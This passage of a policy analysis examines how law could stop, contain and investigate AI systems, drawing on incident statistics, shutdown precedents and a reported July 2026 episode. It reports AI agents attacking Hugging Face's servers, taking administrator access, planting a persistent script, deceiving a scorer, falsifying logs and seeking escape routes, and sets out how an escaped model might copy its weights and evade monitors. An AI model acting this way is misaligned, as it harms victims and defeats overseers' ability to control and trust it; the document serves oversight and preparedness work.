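Perez argues that the phrase "kill switch" makes stopping a system sound like an engineering problem. A switch determines only what can be stopped, so the law must also establish who may order a stop, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts in making and reviewing the decision.

In June the technical question was easy, since Anthropic could cut off access, and the dispute was about the other three questions. The company and the government disagreed about whether the evidence was enough and, most of all, about who should make the final decision on the model's safety. In July no single company had both the knowledge and the ability to stop the attack. OpenAI could have halted its agents but did not know what they were doing, while Hugging Face knew about the attack but could not reach its source. Perez expects this to be common with agents,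 because a developer, a customer and a cloud provider may each be able to stop part of a system while none can stop all of it.

Part of the difficulty in stopping an AI agent is deciding where to interrupt it. To send an email, the model only produces a request, and ordinary software with access to an email account sends the message. Someone can therefore stop the action by revoking a password or closing a connection, whatever the model produces. The law can require companies to keep these controls where the agent cannot alter them.

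Even a simple stop control can fail because nobody uses it. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and got his shirt caught in it. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside him, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The OpenAI staff who let the agents continue after the June alert were in a similar position to the first riders, who could have stopped the machine but did not.

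### What happened in 1,213 incidents

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. He set aside 80 cases to develop his questions and had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently classify the other 1,400. He resolved their disagreements by rules he had registered before applying them to the whole set, and decided the hard cases himself. He then excluded 187 incidents in which AI had been incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

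Nothing stopped the system in 972 cases, or about 80%. Of the 241 stops, companies made 76 by withdrawing or suspending their own products. Agencies ordered 58 and courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. Technical cut-offs inside the systems stopped the remaining 32.

Perez also found that a stop would have been possible in principle in all of the other 972 cases. In 340 of them, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the remaining 632, either the technology to stop the system did not exist, or it existed but nobody had the legal authority to use it.

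| Kind of harm | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, such as deepfakes | 236 | 50 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |
| Total | 506 | 126 |

The overall result supports Perez's view that the gap is mostly in the law, but the results for agents suggest the opposite. Technology was missing in 30 of the 35 cases in this group that involved systems acting on their own over several steps. Of those 30 cases, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. A power to order a shutdown would have done little to help a car that could not detect a lorry in time, but the sample is far too small to say whether the same is true of coding agents.

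The 80% figure also has limitations. Perez did not count it as a stop when a system was withdrawn after the harm was complete, so the 80% includes crashes that were over in a second. People are less likely to report a danger that someone quietly averted, which pushes the figure up. The database consists of public reports, so it cannot show how often AI systems in general go wrong.

The classification is less certain still. In about 80% of cases, Claude and Codex agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60%. On a scale that corrects for chance agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.46 and 0.32. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and changed five, so their agreement does not prove that they were right. He also made a rule that deepfakes and similar content spread through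 platforms count as a gap in the law. Someone who thought the real obstacle was the difficulty of detecting such content would classify many of the 506 cases differently.

Two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. In 2022, a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco. In 2025, xAI's Grok chatbot kept inserting a political theme into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither case resembles an agent scheming to avoid being shut down. Perez used a May 2026 copy of the database, so the July attack is not included.

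### Forty laws and policies

Perez's survey of existing rules found binding requirements to stop in only seven of 40 instruments. This proportion slightly understates what legislators have done, because the 40 include 13 American state laws on companion chatbots and 12 international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Of the remaining 15, seven have some binding provision.

Of the seven laws, only the EU's AI Act, a South Korean law and a Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system in operation. The other four provide for suspending a service or its use. The EU act requires companies to suspend high-risk systems when they see a serious risk. It also requires a stop button, but no public authority may press it. The Korean law lets the head of any central government agency order an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or health, though a company may refuse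 for good cause. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because the law spreads the power across the whole government and gives no one the job of preparing to use it.

Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility most clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension. No instrument in the survey fully explains how the companies involved should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve and when they may restart the system.

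### When stopping is itself dangerous

A refinery holds hot, reactive material under pressure, so simply cutting the power could cause an explosion. Plants therefore shut down in a planned order, with trained operators following written procedures. An automatic system, separate from the normal controls, brings the plant to a safe state if a reading crosses a set limit. In a common design, it also does this if it loses power or a signal, such as when a wire breaks.

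Interrupting an agent can also be dangerous. An agent stopped halfway through moving a hospital's records may leave some records in the old system, some in the new one and some in neither. Stopping an agent does not cancel tasks it has already scheduled. The script that OpenAI's agents planted on Hugging Face's servers would have kept requesting commands after the agents had stopped. A shutdown plan should list what an agent has started elsewhere and who will close each item.

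How people leave a stopped machine can matter as much as stopping it. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train overnight on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic, held by hand brakes and air brakes. The locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down, following railway instructions. Without a running engine to supply air, the air brakes lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Canadian and American regulators responded with rules on securing parked trains. The equivalent for AI would be to revoke a halted agent's passwords and lock its stored files so that no other agent can pick them up, as OpenAI's agents did on 19 July.

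Process plants also offer a model for who should be able to request a shutdown. Federal rules assign emergency shutdowns to "qualified operators", but another worker may be the first to smell gas. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California gave every refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. An AI law could give engineers similar authority, but it would have to require a response to their recommendations, which could otherwise easily be ignored.

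### Grounding aircraft, and letting them fly again

The Federal Aviation Administration's power to ground aircraft is the nearest thing to a public kill switch. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, in March 2019, the agency banned the model from American airspace with immediate effect, before anyone had established the cause. Aircraft already in the air could complete their flights. The FAA issued its order on 13 March, the last of the world's main regulators to act. China had grounded the aircraft on 11 March and Europe on 12 March.

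Those few days did less harm than the previous four months, when regulators let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash. The power to stop a machine quickly is of limited use if officials wait for a second disaster before using it. Making some orders compulsory is one way to reduce the temptation to wait. European law requires national authorities to close a hazardous plant if its safety measures are seriously deficient, whereas under the Kill Switch Act the Secretary "may" act.

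AI law most lacks a procedure for returning a system to service. The FAA lifted its ban on the Boeing 737 MAX in November 2020, once it had specified the software changes and other corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly. In 2013, after two battery incidents on the Boeing 787, it likewise allowed flights to resume once airlines had modified the battery system. Both grounding orders made the return depend on proof that the operator had removed the danger, rather than on a set date or the end of the accident investigation.

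The June episode informally followed a similar course. Anthropic built a fix, government researchers tested it, and access returned first to a few organisations and then to everyone. A statute could require this process. The order would state what the developer had to prove, someone other than the developer would test the fix, and a small group of users would regain access before the rest.

Proving that a fix has worked is harder for an AI agent than for a battery. In July, OpenAI's agents found a new way to use the company's package store a day after it had closed the old routes and resumed tests. A rule that required developers only to repair the known fault would have allowed that restart. An authority should also ask for evidence that the agents have stopped looking for ways out, or that outside experts have failed to find one.

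An order also needs a time limit. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency can order a polluter to stop for up to 60 days without going to court first. With a similar limit for AI, officials who wanted to keep a model switched off would have to gather evidence and renew the order openly. The model would not stay off just because nobody wanted to take responsibility for turning it back on.

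### Objections to a shutdown power

The June directive shows why people fear political misuse. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security notes that some people suspected the government was singling the company out again. Secrecy made that suspicion impossible to test. The safeguards against misuse are mostly procedural, such as published reasons and fast review, although they also depend on the officials' independence. But refusing to create a statutory power would not have protected Anthropic, because the government acted without one.

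A shutdown also harms people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic said the June order recalled a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The Kill Switch Act would require officials to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when they write the rules on shutdown capacity. It would be sensible to require the same before each order. Hospitals and power companies could help by keeping a way to work without any one model. An authority could then follow the FAA's example and let essential tasks finish while it stopped everything else.

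Sometimes the order will be a mistake. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked the moratorium because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then replaced the order with another that had the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An order covering all advanced models could be criticized for the same reason. An order covering every copy of a single model is easier to justify, because the copies have the same weights, so a fault in one is likely to be in all.

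Criminals could also forge an order to shut down a system. Perez cites a test in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent followed his instructions to delete its files, hand over its administrator privileges and shut itself down. Any channel for official orders would need strong proof of who was giving them, or criminals could use a system built to protect a hospital to shut the hospital down.

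The hardest objection to answer is that officials are too slow. OpenAI's agents needed less than 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems. In that time, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have had to hear of the attack, identify whose agents they were, consult two other officials and issue an order. Perez agrees that courts and agencies are least able to handle catastrophes that unfold faster than they can assemble a case.

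An order can still prevent the next attack, just as grounding an aircraft can prevent another crash. For the first few hours, AI companies would need something closer to a refinery's automatic shutdown, with limits the authority has approved in advance. A test environment could shut down as soon as it detected traffic to the internet, or an agent's passwords could expire every hour unless a separate monitor renewed them. Victorian railways used the same principle. A driver who ran over a warning detonator and then saw no further signal had to assume there was danger.

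A limit on internet traffic might have ended OpenAI's run on 8 July, three days before the attack began. The limit would have worked only if the agents could not reach the controls. In 2017, investigators found malware that attackers had built to reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant, but only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

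## What to do when a shutdown order does not stop the system

A shutdown order binds only the company that receives it. Copies of the weights may be outside that company's control because the developer published them, a thief took them or the system copied itself. An agent's program may also be running on a rented or hijacked computer, where it can switch to another company's model if the first becomes unavailable. Stopping the system may also require cutting off a hospital or payment service that cannot operate without it.

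Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. Different companies usually control them. None of the 40 AI laws and policies he surveyed covers the servers, the chips or the power supply.

### How likely this is

People can already create this problem deliberately by running an open-weight model as an agent, because its developer cannot recall it. It is much less certain that a system could escape its developer and operate by itself. It would have to obtain its weights, find computers able to run them, pay for or break into those computers, and keep running while people searched for it.

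In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that two open-weight models had made working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. But the researchers had given the models access to their own weights on an undefended machine, so the trials mainly tested whether a model could copy files and start a program.

AISI's RepliBench tests, published in April 2025, covered more of the sequence. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed within ten attempts in 15 of 20 task groups, and in nine at the hardest settings. Models could rent cloud servers and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat. In December 2025 it reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023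 to 60%.

These tests measured separate skills under controlled conditions, and the models tested are now at least a year old. In any one incident, a system still looks unlikely to escape and then survive independently, but the trend is steep enough that an authority should make a plan before the first case.

The size of the best models helps defenders. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, fill a terabyte. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to 100 megabits a second, sending them takes about 22 hours, which gives the developer time to notice the transfer. Running the model takes at least 13 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which would cost over $600 a day at $2 per chip per hour, so investigators can concentrate on the data centres that rent out such chips. Small models, and agent programs that rely on someone else's model, need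 far less time to transfer and far less hardware to run.

### Detecting it from outside

In June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues studied whether outsiders could detect a loss of control from public sources. They interviewed 14 specialists, listed 12 traces that a system might leave, and chose three methods to develop first:

- collecting conversations, posted by users, in which an AI system deceives or disobeys people
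- searching public internet records for signs that a system has made unexpected connections or copied itself
- comparing what a system tells its operators with what it does.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, has documented hundreds of incidents through its Loss of Control Observatory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes seven warning signs for monitors to look for, including scheming, deception and the unauthorised acquisition of resources.

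The specialists were most confident in monitoring traffic to the few cloud companies that run frontier models, because an agent that depends on such a model must contact one of them at every step. But outsiders can see little of that traffic. Bollinger and colleagues rate the feasibility of detecting replication as low from public sources and high with a regulator's access to private records, which is a good argument for giving regulators that access.

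The researchers propose an international monitoring network. Governments, universities and individual researchers would contribute to it, and philanthropists would fund it at first. National AI safety institutes would connect it to companies' private data. The network would not respond to incidents, because the researchers think a body that did both jobs would do neither well. It would therefore need an authority ready to receive its alerts.

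Nobody has tested these methods on an escaped system, and the findings on behavioural signs come from only three interviews. A capable agent might imitate normal activity, and one that runs entirely on its owner's machine leaves few public traces. Monitoring traffic to model providers would probably not have revealed the July attack, because the agents were running inside OpenAI's own evaluations.

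### Finding the owner

An alert may show where an attack is coming from but not who runs the system behind it. A cloud provider can link an internet address to a customer, and a developer can search its logs for matching activity, but each sees only its own records. American law lets providers give customer records to the government in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. Otherwise, police generally need a subpoena, court order or warrant. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities, but it had not finished the rule when the administration changed a year later.

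### Deciding who is in charge

Developers' public documents leave it unclear who can halt a system. Carlucci and colleagues combined safety frameworks, technical reports and laws into a description of a typical frontier developer and looked for the person or team responsible for each control. They found nobody named as having the power to pause, restrict or reroute a system. Someone could temporarily expand a model's use before an audit, but nobody had an equivalent power to reduce it. Companies may have assigned these responsibilities privately, but an authority would need to know who holds them before an emergency.

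Governments have made only partial plans. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Britain reviewed all 23 of its national emergency response capabilities in 2026, but its risk register treats AI as a long-term pressure rather than a possible sudden emergency.

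In the United States, CISA held two exercises with companies in 2024 on security incidents involving AI. The exercises led to a voluntary information-sharing guide, published in January 2025, but they dealt with cybersecurity rather than a system beyond anyone's control. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, says that no federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

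Researchers have tried to fill the gap. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), an early review of the federal government's readiness, made loss of control one of its three scenarios. RAND, an American research organisation, has since run a scenario called "Robot Insurgency" four times. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how players acted as a committee of the National Security Council and recommended a response to an AI crisis. The exercise did not commit any agency to anything. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), also from RAND, recommends better protection of model weights and stronger safety cultures, which would make an escape less likely.

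According to the online essay *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, CLTR's Jess Whittlestone and Tommy Shaffer Shane start from the possibility that models "could be widely proliferated within a few years". They want governments to prepare to respond to crises as well as to prevent them.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to work out what a government would need in an AI crisis. The team rated 13 government capabilities, such as containing a model or coordinating with other countries, against a range of crises. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, and governments would have to prepare nearly all of them in advance. A government that had prepared only half might therefore be little better off than one that had prepared none. The team had identified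 65 capabilities but rated only these 13, with at most two ratings each, and it treats the results as illustrative. Its cheapest recommendation, that governments name a lead institution for each type of crisis now, doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

### Cutting off the system

Once someone is in charge, they must get several private companies to act. The table shows who could perform each task and what current law requires of them.

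| Task | Who can act | Legal duty as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Developer, victim, cloud provider | Developers must report some incidents in California and the EU; no AI law makes cloud providers search for escaped agents |
| Attribute | Cloud provider, developer, police | Companies must obey warrants and subpoenas; emergency disclosure is voluntary in the US |
| Take command | National government | No US law names a lead agency for loss of control |
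| Cut computing power | Cloud provider, data centre | No duty in AI law; courts can order it, and EU cybersecurity authorities have some powers |
| Revoke credentials | Service that issued them | Mostly security rules and contracts; no general duty to revoke at an AI authority's request |
| Stop payments | Bank, payment company | Must obey freezing orders and sanctions; US banks must report suspicious transactions |
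| Cut network access | Internet provider, domain registry | Court orders; broad emergency powers in some countries |
| Restore services | Hospital, bank, utility | Continuity rules in some sectors, but none requires the ability to work without AI |
| Confirm the stop | Developer, cloud provider, investigators | No general duty; the AI Kill Switch Act would make officials verify a developer's compliance |

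Perez would let the AI regulator issue emergency orders to cloud companies, model-hosting services and the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools. Officials could use this power only to prevent serious and imminent harm. Each order would identify the activity to stop, limit disruption to other customers and set conditions for resuming service. It would expire after a short period unless officials justified it again. Perez would also require a shared plan, in place before an agent enters service, that binds everyone whose help would be needed to stop it.

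His survey covered only AI rules, and general law fills part of the gap. The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, known as NIS2, requires large cloud providers to give a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. It also lets national authorities issue binding instructions to prevent or remedy such an incident. An authority might use those instructions against an agent that was attacking a provider's systems, but it would be harder to use them against one that had rented a server and was paying its bills. In Britain, ministers can have a communications provider's service suspended or restricted to protect public safety, but this could cut off thousands of other customers.

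Perez also discusses chips that would stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renewed their authorisation. Withholding renewal could stop even a copy of the system that nobody had located. But chips already in use lack the feature, and whoever controlled the renewals would gain power over much ordinary computing.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends matching the response to the type of incident. Accidents, such as agents interacting too fast for people to follow, would trigger automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. If a system deliberately resists control, officials would escalate gradually, from closer monitoring to isolating networks and, in the worst case, shutting down power supplies. SC Media's *AI kill switch legislation proposed amid concerns over rogue agents* likewise reports that experts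 support layered measures, from slowing an agent down to dividing up the network it uses.

Officials may not know which type they face. The July agents coordinated in a way nobody had planned, which resembles an accident, but they also tried to deceive a scorer. It would be safer to let automatic limits act first in every case and to escalate only if they fail to contain the system. Shutting down a power grid could itself kill many people, so a head of government should make that decision, not an AI regulator.

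### What botnet takedowns show

A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. To dismantle one, police have to stop software on thousands of other people's computers. An authority might have to do much the same with an escaped AI agent.

Early containment efforts relied on voluntary cooperation. After the Conficker worm began spreading in November 2008, antivirus companies, domain registries and internet providers formed a group to contain it. A participant quoted by Perez recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

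In April 2011, the US Justice Department obtained a court order to replace the servers controlling the Coreflood botnet. The new servers sent infected American computers a command to stop running the malware, and signals from those computers fell by about 90% in under two weeks. But the malware started again whenever a computer was restarted, so the government had to keep sending the command until owners removed the program. Since December 2016, a single American judge has been able to authorise searches of infected computers in five or more court districts at once. In August 2023, the FBI took over the Qakbot botnet, which had infected more than 700,000 computers, and sent infected computers a program that removed the malware.

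An AI authority could adopt the legal method used in botnet takedowns. A judge would approve a narrow command in advance, and officials would later tell the owners of the affected machines what the command had done. The technical method would work less well, because it relies on taking over the servers that send botnet malware its commands. An agent with its own copy of the weights may have no such server, and it might react to the attempt. Police also often spend months preparing a takedown. To act faster, an AI authority would need applications drafted in advance and a judge on call.

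### Keeping essential services running

Officials will hesitate to switch off a system that hospitals depend on. Gruetzemacher argues that preparing for a shutdown makes officials more likely to order one when they should.

Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service without AI, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, authorising payments or supplying water. Regulators in each sector would set that minimum. Physical equipment controlled by an agent would need a manual stop that anyone nearby could use. Some actions would take effect only after a delay, so people could cancel a bank transfer or recover deleted files. Institutions would also keep offline copies of essential records. The authority would need a fallback too, in case its own staff relied on the system they had to stop.

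These measures cost money every year and may never be used. They can also decay. For example, nurses who always use an AI system to sort patients will get slower at doing it themselves. A regulator should therefore require drills with the system switched off, instead of accepting a written plan.

Bank regulators already judge such plans. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act requires the largest American banks to file "living wills" that explain how they could fail without bringing down the financial system. In April 2016, regulators rejected the plans of five large banks. Wells Fargo's revised plan still fell short that December, so regulators barred the bank from setting up new international banking units or buying non-bank businesses until it fixed the problems. The authority could similarly require a frontier developer to list the essential services that depend on its model and show how each would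 manage without it. It could also block new contracts with such services until the plan was credible.

Even a good plan may go unused. Credit Suisse had planned for its own failure, as Swiss rules required, but when it collapsed in March 2023, the government instead arranged a sale to its rival UBS over a weekend.

Restoring a service also means reversing what the agent did. Carlucci and colleagues derive safety requirements from each hazard by specifying that it must never occur and what to do if it does. They also identify a 30-minute monitoring delay as a possible weakness. With that delay, an agent that makes one change a minute will have made 30 before the first alert. Its operator therefore needs a record of every change, stored where the agent cannot alter it, and a tested way to return to an earlier version.

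### Confirming that nothing still runs

Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat puts everyone back where they started. Even an apparent success may not last. The FBI removed the Qakbot malware from infected computers but announced no arrests, and by December 2023 Microsoft had found criminals distributing a new version.

An authority cannot prove that no copy of the model exists anywhere, but it can check narrower facts. The developer can account for every running version of the model and everyone who had access to the weights. Services can confirm that they have revoked each password the agent used, and the owners of affected servers can rebuild them from clean copies. Network records kept by another company can show whether any transfer as large as the weights left the developer's network.

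If the records are complete and show no outside transfer of the model's weights, the authority can reasonably restore services in stages and keep watching for several weeks. If they show a transfer, or if nobody kept records, it should treat the incident as open and ask cloud providers to keep looking for the model.

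## Investigating incidents

Once an AI system has stopped, someone has to find out what it did and why, which is a different job from enforcement. To fine a developer, a regulator must prove that the company broke a rule. It could prove that a report was late without learning why hundreds of agents joined an attack. An investigator may find that nobody broke a rule because it was badly written, or that the regulator's own inspectors missed a warning. Few regulators would willingly publish such findings about themselves. Engineers are also likely to speak more openly to people who cannot punish their employer.

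A good inquiry needs unaltered evidence, the power to demand more of it, staff who understand it and the freedom to publish. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had the expertise, but OpenAI controlled most of the other things they needed.

### The METR and Redwood inquiry

OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research while its own investigation was still running. Under an agreement of 29 July 2026, the two organisations would answer seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what the agents did and why, and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. OpenAI added a question about whether the test had contributed to the behaviour.

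The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes worked. METR had publicly argued for investigating such root causes, and acknowledged that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. METR also could not examine whether the agents had used their message board to attack anyone else. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned in August, when METR was finishing its work, that its agents had breached an Australian government statistics portal in June. OpenAI confirmed this publicly on 23 September.

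The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and could request data, but could not retrieve it themselves from the company's systems. The table shows how much the findings depended on the two visits OpenAI added to the original two days.

| Visit | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts at first, then about 200 more; the full message board only late on the last day | The investigators could not draw confident conclusions |
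| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with more time and computing | They understood the agents' reasoning better, but found that most of the relevant activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | Nearly 1,200 transcripts, partly overlapping with the earlier set | They reconstructed the agents' joint projects and discovered that some had falsified their logs |

On the second visit, METR took 15 messages about the attack and searched its transcripts for the agents that had written them, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the activity, and assembled a fuller set. If the inquiry had ended after the planned two days, its report would not have included the falsified logs.

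The inquiry also helped correct the first public account. On 21 July, OpenAI attributed the attack to models including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model", which suggested that it planned to release the second model. In August, OpenAI said the second model was a research prototype never intended for release. METR found that this prototype accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and Sol for about 5%. Perez notes that the August reports also replaced the early picture of a single system straying from its task.

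METR could not rule out that a few agents ran on other models, or that agents had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it. METR also did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check the company's claims.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' written reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private version. OpenAI also cut some details of how it had trained and used the prototype. To offset these limits, METR stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted it.

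METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI. Its need for companies to keep inviting it was a bigger threat to its independence. METR acknowledges that it worried about discouraging developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not have had to weigh that risk.

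Hugging Face had no right to the evidence either. Its chief executive asked OpenAI on X to release the agents' records, according to Ticong's *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (2026).

### Preserving the evidence

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by 19 July its agents had administrator access to the system that held it. They could have edited or deleted messages, though METR thinks this is unlikely. Many transcripts also had gaps, often because an agent's working environment had reset and wiped its recent history. The transcripts did not record the time of each action, so METR had to reconstruct the order of events and check its method against exact times for 20 actions.

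Aircraft investigators have lost evidence in a similar way. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the latest two hours, and nobody switched it off in time after landing, so it recorded over the sound of the accident. Congress responded by requiring airliners to carry recorders that keep 25 hours.

An AI law could require developers to record every action their agents take, with the time, and to send the records immediately to storage that the agents cannot reach. After an alert, the developer would also have to keep the exact version of the model, its settings and filters, the tools it could use and any files it had shared. Keeping every record forever would be expensive, so developers might be allowed to delete ordinary records after a few months unless an investigator ordered otherwise. The AI Kill Switch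 Act's duty to preserve evidence would begin only with a shutdown order, and the July attack ended before any official could have issued one.

Containing a model can also conflict with preserving it for investigators. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype after the incident, which was a sensible precaution but prevented METR from questioning it or running it again. A law could require the developer to keep such a model in an isolated facility where investigators could run it under supervision.

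Even then, a rerun might not repeat the behaviour. Models usually choose each word partly at random, and a small difference early in a long task can lead to a very different result. The July agents also reacted to one another and to websites that have since changed. If one run in 20,000 started such an episode, investigators who repeated 1,000 runs would have about a 5% chance of seeing one. A model might also detect that the rerun is a test and behave better.

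A more practical method is to start from a recorded decision. Investigators could give the model everything an agent had seen up to the moment it discovered the message board, then let it choose its next step a thousand times. If it joined the board in 400 of those runs, the original choice was not a rare outcome. This method requires the model's weights and a complete transcript. It shows how likely the choice was in that situation, but may not reveal what in training caused it.

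Failure to reproduce an incident should therefore count as weak evidence that a model is safe. In July there was already evidence that the message board was not an isolated case, because METR found that other agents had set up a different one about five hours earlier.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

The usual model for an investigator of AI incidents is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates every civil aircraft accident in the United States and serious accidents on railways, roads, pipelines and water. It began inside the Department of Transportation in 1967. Congress made it fully independent in 1975 so that it could criticise the department, which includes the Federal Aviation Administration.

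The NTSB establishes the probable cause of an accident and recommends ways to prevent another. It can enter an accident site, examine records and issue subpoenas that courts will enforce, but it cannot fine an airline, ground an aircraft or change a rule.

The NTSB's "party system" lets it use outside expertise. After a crash, it may invite the airline, the manufacturer, the engine maker and the pilots' union to join the investigation as parties. They supply engineers who work under the NTSB's direction. Lawyers and insurers cannot take part. Parties help gather facts and can propose conclusions, but they do not write the analysis. They must not release information without permission. After Boeing discussed the panel investigation with reporters in 2024, the NTSB stopped giving the company access to the information investigators were gathering.

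In an AI inquiry, the parties might be the developer, the victim and the cloud provider. As a party, Hugging Face would have seen the evidence as the investigation progressed. But RAND researchers warned in 2000 that companies facing lawsuits over a crash have a conflict of interest when they help investigate it. The problem would be worse in AI because the developer may be the only party that understands its model. A public investigator would need enough machine-learning researchers of its own to notice when the developer's explanation was wrong.

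NTSB recommendations are not binding, but the Secretary of Transportation must answer those addressed to the department within 90 days and give reasons for refusing any. Private companies have no general duty to answer. In 2018 the NTSB recommended 25-hour cockpit voice recorders for new and existing airliners. The FAA resisted requiring them in existing aircraft because of the cost, and Congress overruled it only in 2024, after the recording from an Alaska Airlines flight was overwritten. An AI law could require developers to answer recommendations too, so that a company that rejected one would still have to explain why publicly.

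### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden's 2021 cybersecurity order called for a review board modelled on the NTSB, as PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents* reported. The resulting Cyber Safety Review Board was part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Its members, who were government officials and industry experts, served part-time, and it had no subpoena power.

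The Cyber Safety Review Board could still produce a tough report when a company cooperated. In 2024 it found that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into officials' email, and that the company's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had published a probable cause for the intrusion that it later could not support, and took months to correct it. Without outside questioning, the correction might have taken longer.

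The Cyber Safety Review Board's main weaknesses were legal. It relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily, and the executive branch influenced what it examined. President Biden had ordered it to start with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies reached federal agencies through a software update, but it reviewed a software flaw instead and never reviewed the hack. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2024) held a hearing on the board that January, but Congress did not make it permanent.

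*A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), which DHS proposed to Congress, would have given the board subpoena power and reserved seats for the Justice Department and the FBI. Outside members could have come from software suppliers and security companies. A company would therefore have described its failures to a board that included prosecutors and perhaps its competitors.

In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. The administration did not need Congress's consent because the board existed only by executive order.

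### Markey's board and its House rival

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, announced a bill on 24 September 2026 that would avoid several of these weaknesses. It would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations by statute. The president would appoint its five members to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three could belong to one party. This structure is nearly identical to the NTSB's.

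Johnson reports that the board could subpoena witnesses and would employ engineers, malware analysts and digital forensic experts. It would also examine near misses and gaps in federal oversight, so it could criticise a regulator. It would not assign legal fault or liability. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* adds that the board would have to publish its findings, and that organisations and individuals could report near misses through a voluntary, anonymised system.

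It is less clear whether the board could investigate an incident that harmed only private companies. Johnson describes its remit as attacks on federal information systems or critical infrastructure, so Hugging Face would qualify only if it counted as critical infrastructure. It plausibly does, because the government treats information technology as a critical sector, but a company that wanted to avoid a subpoena could contest this. ExecutiveGov describes a wider remit, covering non-federal systems and "particularly" those that support critical infrastructure. Under wording like that, infrastructure would be a priority rather than a requirement, and the board could probably investigate the July attack.

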